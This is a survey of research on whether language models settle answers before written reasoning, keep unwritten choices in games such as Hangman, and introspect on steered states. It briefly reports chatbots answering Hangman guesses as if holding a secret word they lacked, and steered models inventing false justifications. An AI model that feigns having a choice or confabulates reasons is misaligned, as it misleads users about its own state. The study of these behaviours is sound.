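A model might already have an answer before it starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. They probed the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

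| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer is hardest to predict where the reasoning helps most, as one would expect if the model works out some answers only while it reasons.

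Cox and colleagues also took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. They take this as direct support for the idea that the answer exists before the reasoning. The result does show that the models can usually answer correctly without the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the answer was stored at the colon. A model could also work out the answer from the question when it has to give it, and deleting the reasoning wouldn't change that answer either.

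Reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer had a larger effect. On the anachronism task, it changed more than half of the answers in every model, although probes had predicted the answers to this task almost perfectly. Later text can therefore still change an answer that is readable at the start.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding it at every token after the colon. This often flipped the answer, and it worked better than adding random directions of the same length. Sometimes the model supported its new answer with a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it reasoned from true facts to a conclusion that did not follow.

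These flips don't show that an early answer survives the reasoning, because the edit supplied the new answer again at every step. Cox and colleagues also left the colon's own state unchanged. If the model had stored the original answer there, it was still available to later tokens, but the steering overrode it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) raises the same issue for decisions about whether to call an external tool. It reports that model activity before the reasoning predicts the decision, though predictability dips about 5% of the way through the reasoning. Steering flipped some decisions and usually lengthened the reasoning, as the models resisted the change or justified it. Such flips are evidence of a lasting early decision only if the steering stops before the reasoning begins.

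Editing a model's hidden state at a single token has changed short answers given soon after a question, and the format of a final line after long reasoning. The equivalent test for the yes-or-no tasks would change the state from "yes" to "no" at the colon alone, then let the model reason. If the answer flipped, the crossed test proposed for brief steering could show whether the hidden states or the newly written reasoning had carried the edit's effect to the answer.

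## Can a model keep a choice that it has not written down?

Asking a model to think of any object tests whether it keeps an earlier decision better than asking it for a rhyme. A rhyme is a poor test because the prompt favours much the same words each time the model works it out. The request for an object leaves thousands of options open, so a model that chose again at each later token could easily get a different one. If its answers always fit one object, that suggests it chose the object early and kept it.

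A fixed bias can also produce consistency. Suppose a model keeps nothing and picks option *i* afresh with probability *p*ᵢ whenever it needs one. The chance that two picks agree is

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model has stored no choice and picks independently each time, two picks from ten equally likely options agree 10% of the time. If it picks one option 90% of the time, two picks agree at least 81% of the time.

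Sampling tokens is the only source of randomness in a model's output, so a choice the model hasn't written down has to be the same every time it processes the same text. This makes the choice impossible to distinguish from a fixed bias using outputs alone. Only editing the hidden states can show whether the model reuses the choice at later tokens or recomputes it. Inconsistent answers are easier to interpret because they are evidence against the model using a single stored choice.

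### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The paper argues that the chatbot never settles on an object. Instead, it makes up each answer as it goes, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects.

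The evidence is that when the person gives up, asks for the object, and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, the new reply sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Both replies start from the same text, and therefore from the same hidden states. If those states had contained one definite object and the chatbot had reported it, both replies would have named it.

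Shanahan and colleagues don't report how often the object changes. They note that the problem is easy to fix by having the chatbot record its object in a hidden monologue or in code. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise. It compares the chatbot's game to a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the questions create the answer.

### Thinking of a number

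Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told each of 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10. They then added a standard reply saying that the model had done so, and asked whether the number was, say, 4. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1.

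For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, meaning they answered "no" for almost every number. Newer models and reasoning models did not reliably do better. The total was 0 for GPT-4.1, 0.03 for o4-mini, 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.98 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

A total near 1 doesn't show that a model holds a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, but it said yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before each question was the same every time, so a single stored number should have received nearly all the yeses. When sampling was almost deterministic, 7 received 89.5% and the total was 0.99. Either a stored 7 or a bias towards 7 would produce that result.

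A total near 0 is ambiguous too. Most guesses in such a game are wrong, so a model may tend to answer "no" whatever its hidden states contain. Asking the model to name the number would avoid this problem.

In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked the model to think of an object and compare it with others in size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of its games reached 250 questions without a contradiction. They attribute this to the lack of a stored object, but most of the contradictions evidently have some other cause, because only 27.5% of games reached the end even when GPT-4o was told the object at every step and given the correct rankings.

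In the third test, which resembles a magic trick, the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. The instructions guarantee that a number set aside along the way will match the last one remaining. Without written reasoning, no model reported a matching pair in more than 26% of trials. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 did so in every trial, o3-mini in 96.7% and o4-mini in only 36%.

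Written reasoning helps here because the model can pick four numbers at the end and work through all the steps in writing, so it doesn't need to have kept any numbers from the start. Huang and colleagues therefore treat this success as a way around the problem.

### Hangman with and without notes

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues had models choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates, including the revealed word, that all fitted the game so far. A model passed only if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest. They also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

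All four models write private reasoning before they reply, and chat software normally deletes this reasoning between turns. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed when the researchers deleted the reasoning and when they kept it.

| Model | Hangman, deleted | Hangman, kept | Illness, deleted | Illness, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
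| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

In Hangman, a short private note that a separate step updates after each turn worked about as well. Pass rates with the simplest kind of note were 76% to 100%.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model with access only to the public conversation must fail. Suppose the letters so far fit both "planet" and "closet", and the player guesses "A". The right reply depends on which word is the secret, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives each possible reply the same probability in both and can't be right in both.

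The proof rules out a secret that could have been either word, but it does not rule out a model that always plays "planet". Such a model would answer consistently even while the letters on the board left other words possible. GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" far more often than any other secret, yet it passed only 12% of its Hangman games without its reasoning, so the bias did little to keep its answers consistent.

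In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chatbots. Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" in its reasoning and showed six blanks. When the player guessed "A", it named the word as "JUNGLE" in its new reasoning and replied that there was no A. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered the guess as if they had a word. When later asked a question that urged them to admit they had no word, all three did.

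When Gemini first wrote the six blanks, their hidden states could contain information from its reasoning about "GALAXY". That information is lost once the software drops the reasoning and rebuilds the states from the visible text, so Gemini's mistake does not show that hidden states can't hold a word. Clearing the cache normally changes nothing because the software feeds all the text back in, but here it leaves out the reasoning.

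The exception suggests a cleaner test, in which a researcher could use an open model to keep the original keys and values for the blanks and delete only those for the reasoning. If the model still played "galaxy", its hidden states would have carried a randomly chosen word that the visible text never contained.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar gap between written and unwritten choices. The researchers give a model ten numbered options. When the context states that the secret choice is number 8, the model assigns that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When the researchers instead sample an option from the model and add it to the conversation, later answers follow it, but this doesn't show that the model had chosen it earlier. The paper says its results leave open whether models can retain a hidden choice.

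### Putting a word in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the reply instead of letting the model answer. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually called it an accident.

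Lindsey then reran the conversation, but added a steering vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states while it processed the original sentence. The vector was the difference between the model's state when asked to talk about bread and its average state for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

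In a control across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding a vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the injected content had to match the inserted word. In a second control, adding the "bread" vector later, while the model processed the question about its intention, did not have the effect either. The model's verdict therefore depends on content at positions before the inserted word.

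The edit worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many older Claude models showed smaller ones.

### What does the model look back at?

Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge an inserted word. It could use the original sentence to work out again what it would have said, or it could read what it had predicted at the time, which is still in the saved keys and values. Lindsey favours the second explanation for Opus 4 and 4.1, but says a model could also use something in between.

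The experiment is evidence that the model looks back at earlier states, but those states need not contain a prediction. The vector was added to the states of the sentence itself, so it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. A model that recomputed its answer would then also arrive at "bread". In the terms used for couplets, the edit may have changed a stored constraint instead of a stored plan. The model could still copy the sentence correctly during the injection, so the edit did not grossly damage the text, but it may still have changed what the text seemed to be about.

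It would help to add "bread" only at the last token before the inserted word, where the model predicts its answer. This would leave the sentence's states unchanged, so if the model still accepted the word, it would more likely be reading its earlier prediction.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, using open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". In 50 responses to each request, the instruction-tuned model kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied more. G. and Lindsey conclude that the tuned model commits to a topic before its first word, but a strong bias towards one food would give the same result.

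They inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" and asked the model whether somebody had written the start of its answer. For five kinds of topic, the model put the probability at 56% to 99%. They then replaced the saved keys and values of the open request with those from a request to describe haggis, or the equivalent for the other topics. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

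The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict, so the model must read the request's saved states when it needs them. But those states came from a request that named haggis, so the verdict may reflect only that the answer matched the request. As in Lindsey's experiment, the edit may have changed the apparent request rather than a choice the model had made in response to it. A fairer test would swap states between two runs of the same open request, worded slightly differently so that the model tends to choose different foods.

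### Replications and objections

Most follow-up work concerns a different experiment by Lindsey, which tests whether the model can detect a concept injected into its hidden states. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, with essentially no false alarms.

*Latent Introspection* (2026), the replication most relevant to storage, steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn. The steering had stopped by the time the model was asked about it, so the model could detect it only through the saved keys and values. A better prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.2%. The information was evidently stored under both prompts, so a model's denial is weak evidence that its earlier states contain nothing.

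Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is odd without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told about the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to anything unusual. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that open models detected injections with no false positives, and finds that this ability comes from post-training and has no single simple cause.

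The objection about unusual states applies less to the "bread" experiment. Injecting an unrelated word also puts the model in an unusual state, but it did not make the model accept "bread". The more serious worry is that the vector changed how the model read the sentence, and Singh and colleagues' comparison suggests how to check this. If the model only judges whether "bread" suits the context, a prompt that suggests bread should also make it accept the word, without any injection.

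### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The number and Hangman games test whether a model makes a choice without writing it down and then sticks to it. Lindsey's experiment tests whether a model can use content that a researcher has inserted into its earlier states. A model could use such content and still not create any when asked to think of a number.

A model doesn't need to have made an earlier choice to disown a word either. Suppose that after a sentence about a painting, the model gives "frame" a 30% probability, "colour" 25% and "bread" almost none. It can disown "bread" because it had given the word such a low probability, even though it had not chosen "frame" or "colour". The same probabilities would make its answer change when somebody regenerates it, as in twenty questions.

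Models can also keep a word active without writing it when the prompt supplies the word. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and found a representation of aquariums in the hidden states of the copied words that was stronger than when the models were told not to think about them. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports the same effect in a smaller model, and *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* finds above-baseline representations in three model families, down to models with 270 million parameters. But the word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so the model could read it from there at each new token.

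None of these studies combines the two approaches. An experiment could do so by injecting "4" into the reply that says the model has thought of a number, stopping the injection, and then asking about each number in turn. If the model answered yes only to 4, it could evidently use a stored number, and would usually fail because it does not form one. If it still favoured 7 or answered no to every number, either the injection missed the states that the model uses, or the model does not use earlier states in this game.

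## Why would training favour storing a plan or recomputing it?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, which doesn't explicitly require a plan. If a model learns to store "rabbit" at a newline, the most likely reason is that doing so improved its predictions of the next word or of later words.

### How a later word can reward earlier computation

Training computes a loss at every token, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct one, and adjusts the weights to lower the total. Because later tokens attend to earlier positions, the loss at "rabbit" depends partly on what the model computed at the newline. If ℓ*ⱼ* is the loss at position *j* and θ*ᵢ* stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i* (they are the same weights everywhere), the gradient that guides the adjustment is

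$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* change the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones, so they can reward a stored plan.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which earlier states become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token also happen to be useful later. For example, a model has to recognise the words "grab it" to predict what follows them, and the same representation can later supply the rhyme.

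A stored plan could arise as pre-caching or as a breadcrumb. Representing "rabbit" at the newline would be pre-caching if it didn't help the model predict "His", the first word of the next line. But if knowing the likely ending makes that first word easier to predict, the loss at the newline would itself favour representing "rabbit", and the plan would be a breadcrumb.

### Training without the later reward

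To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, leaving out the terms with *j* > *i*. Later tokens can still use earlier states, but their losses no longer affect how the model learns to compute those states. The more a myopic model falls behind an ordinary one, the more the task depends on pre-caching.

They first built a task that should require it. At each position, the model receives a random number *xₙ* and a switch *zₙ*, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

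$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The model only repeats the current number unless the switch is on, when it needs the sines of the previous ten. A two-layer model can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten in its second. If it stores no sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once. The table gives the chance that a given sine is never needed, (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, where *p* is the chance that the switch is on at each position, and the loss divided by *p*. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

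| *p* | Sine never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Probes confirmed that the ordinary models computed each sine at its own position, even at *p* = 0.01, where nine sines in ten go unused. Training can therefore favour storing a result that is seldom used, at least if the model has spare capacity and no good way to compute it later.

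The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models gain from earlier states.

They then trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The models had already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some features that they could not have learned from myopic training alone. A rhyme plan would also barely change an average over ordinary text, because it affects only a few words in an uncommon kind of writing.

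### Shared weights as a third explanation

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third source of such features, called circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at some positions may also appear at positions where it does nothing. This might explain why probes find the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B even though patching the newline hardly changes the ending. Heads that copy a rhyme sound to positions where it is useful may also copy it to the newline.

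Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories and found a far larger myopic gap than GPT-2's, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues also block this training, which makes it harder for a model to learn to use attention at all.

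Pre-caching also includes much that people wouldn't call planning. In one artificial task, the model must find which token most often follows "A". An ordinary model can use its first layer to mark each token that comes after an "A" and its second layer to attend to the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token, and myopic models never learned the task. But the mark only records information about earlier text and contains no plan for a later word.

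Rofin and colleagues removed individual features at one position in Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear map that predicts tokens up to five places ahead. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, the test used general text, and Jacopin found no working plan at the newline in this model. A feature for a rhyme sound could also affect later predictions strongly without indicating any particular word in the next five.

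### What a stored result saves

Storing a result leaves the layers at later tokens with less to do, since they also have to handle the grammar and sense of the current phrase. It doesn't allow a longer chain of steps before a word, because a later token can read the newline's layer-20 result only after going through 20 layers of its own.

Storing the result saves more work when the model detects only in a late layer that the result is needed. Qwen3 models retrieve the rhyme sound once certain features indicate that the line is about to end. Suppose a 40-layer model detects this in layer 30. If it then retrieves only a sound, it has fewer than ten layers left to find a word that rhymes and fits the sentence, whereas if "rabbit" is already stored at the newline, it only has to copy the word.

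Several tokens can also share one stored result. In the sine task with the switch always on, ten later positions use each sine, so storing it replaces ten calculations with one. Storing a planned rhyme saves less computation if few words depend on it. In Gemma2 9B, the two heads that read the rhyme mattered at only a few tokens in each line. If a model uses the rhyme only for the last word, storing it avoids no repeated calculation.

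### Computing a state from the whole prefix

The main reason to look up the rhyme late is that attention keeps "grab it" readable at every later token. By the end of the line, the model can also use the words that the rhyme has to fit.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how models keep track of a changing situation. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 reshufflings of three or five objects, and the models had to give the current order after each reshuffling. The obvious method is to apply each reshuffling to the order at the previous position. In a transformer, however, each such update has to read a result from the layer below, so eight reshufflings take seven layers and 100 take 99.

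A quicker method uses the fact that reshufflings can be combined in groups, since

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Each layer can double the number of reshufflings that a position has combined, so combining eight takes three layers and combining a hundred takes seven. Patching and probing results fitted this method in some models and, in others, a variant that first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating, although they note that matching the expected pattern doesn't prove that a model uses a particular method.

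The grouped method mixes storing and recomputing. Later tokens reuse partial results from earlier positions, but not the finished order from the previous position, which tends to appear in higher layers, too late for lower layers at the next position to use. A plan that the model revised at every word by reading the previous version would face the same limit. A fixed rhyme word would avoid it, because every later token can read the word from the newline in the same layer.

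In ordinary language, models seem to do even less in advance. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and the start of a sentence about one box's contents. At the last token before the answer in CodeLlama 13B, probes predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes predicting which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The model apparently gathers the information it needs once the sentence has named the box.

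Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model worked through the changes in order across its layers. They suspect that the model behaves differently here than in the reshuffling task because the text names every object, so the model can look the objects up. This shortcut causes errors because the model handles "remove" by suppressing the object everywhere instead of only in the box it came from.

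### When training supplies the correct words

Language models are trained with teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where they would have written something else. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to plan at all.

Their test is a simple maze in which several arms lead out from a central point and one ends at the goal. The prompt lists the links in random order, and the model has to write out the route from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead. After that, training supplies the previous point on the route, so the model can find the next one by looking up a single link. Once it has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing more about finding the goal from the later steps, and has to learn the first step from that step's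 loss alone.

The models learned the shortcut and picked the first step at random. With five arms, they reached the goal about one time in five, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. Given a random first step, most models followed that arm to its end regardless of the goal. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, also failed, so attention isn't the cause.

Models could learn the task when they wrote the route backwards from the goal, which needs no planning. Hiding the correct route during training and having the models predict all its points at once also worked on some of the easier mazes, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of this kind of benefit. It analyses a simplified path task in which a loss on a later token leads to a solution that next-token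 training misses.

The maze argument partly applies to verse, though a line of verse seldom reveals its next word as completely as the maze does. When a model trains on a couplet ending in "like a starving rabbit", the text supplies "starving" whether or not the model had prepared for it. The model can then predict "rabbit" correctly by retrieving the rhyme at the last moment. Preparing earlier helps only by slightly improving predictions of words such as "starving".

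### Training a model to predict its next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a goal to training that does reward a good summary of the past. A small extra network receives the model's final-layer state *hₜ* and the next token, and has to predict the following state:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=p_\psi(h_t,x_{t+1})$$

The model trains along with this extra network, so it learns to produce states that the network can predict. If the prediction were perfect, *hₜ* would have to contain everything from the past that matters for the future, because the network can't look back at earlier tokens. Developers discard the network after training.

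The method, called NextLat, solved the mazes almost every time. Teoh and colleagues measured compactness in models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The effective rank in the table is roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary. The next column shows how often a model produces identical continuations for two routes that have reached the same place and have the same destination.

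| Training goal | Effective rank | Identical continuations | Valid routes despite random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 160.1 | 65% | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 57.7 | 64% | 95% |
| Next hidden state | 52.7 | 71% | 95% |

The states became more compact, but training on several future tokens produced most of the same reduction in rank. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and next-token prediction became slightly worse.

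*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) used the method in small models trained on 10 million words. The method improved five of seven language-understanding scores and the fit to human reading times, though changing the architecture mattered more for grammar. These measures don't show whether the states were more compact.

A compact final-layer state also isn't a stored plan in the sense of the couplet experiments, because no attention layer follows it and later tokens can't read it. They have to build their own state from what lower layers hold at earlier positions. NextLat therefore encourages a model to represent what matters for the future at every token, but the model could do this by copying a plan forward or by recomputing it each time.

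### Why planning might grow with scale

In Qwen3, larger models are better at rhyming and at choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning, especially backward planning, is hard to learn. The model must represent the later word and adapt the words before it, and the mechanism for adapting them differs between tasks such as choosing "an" before "accountant" and preparing a rhyme. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has used up simpler ways of reducing its loss, and it may learn to plan first in the most common cases. A small model may have enough capacity to plan for the article but not for a rhyming couplet.

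Hanna and Ameisen did not test this hypothesis by training models under different conditions. The growing myopic gap in Pythia fits it, and so do the mid-sized Qwen3 models that have weak "accountant" features but still choose the wrong article. Use of the newline fits less well because it doesn't follow model size. Greater size may give a model the capacity to plan without determining where it keeps the plan.

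Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses could increase the pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own badly chosen words. However, the base version of Gemma 2 2B already planned in some programming problems without such training. Reinforcement learning could also reward recovering from bad choices. A model that often starts lines that are hard to finish with a rhyme can improve by choosing the rhyme earlier, or by getting better at finding a word that still fits.
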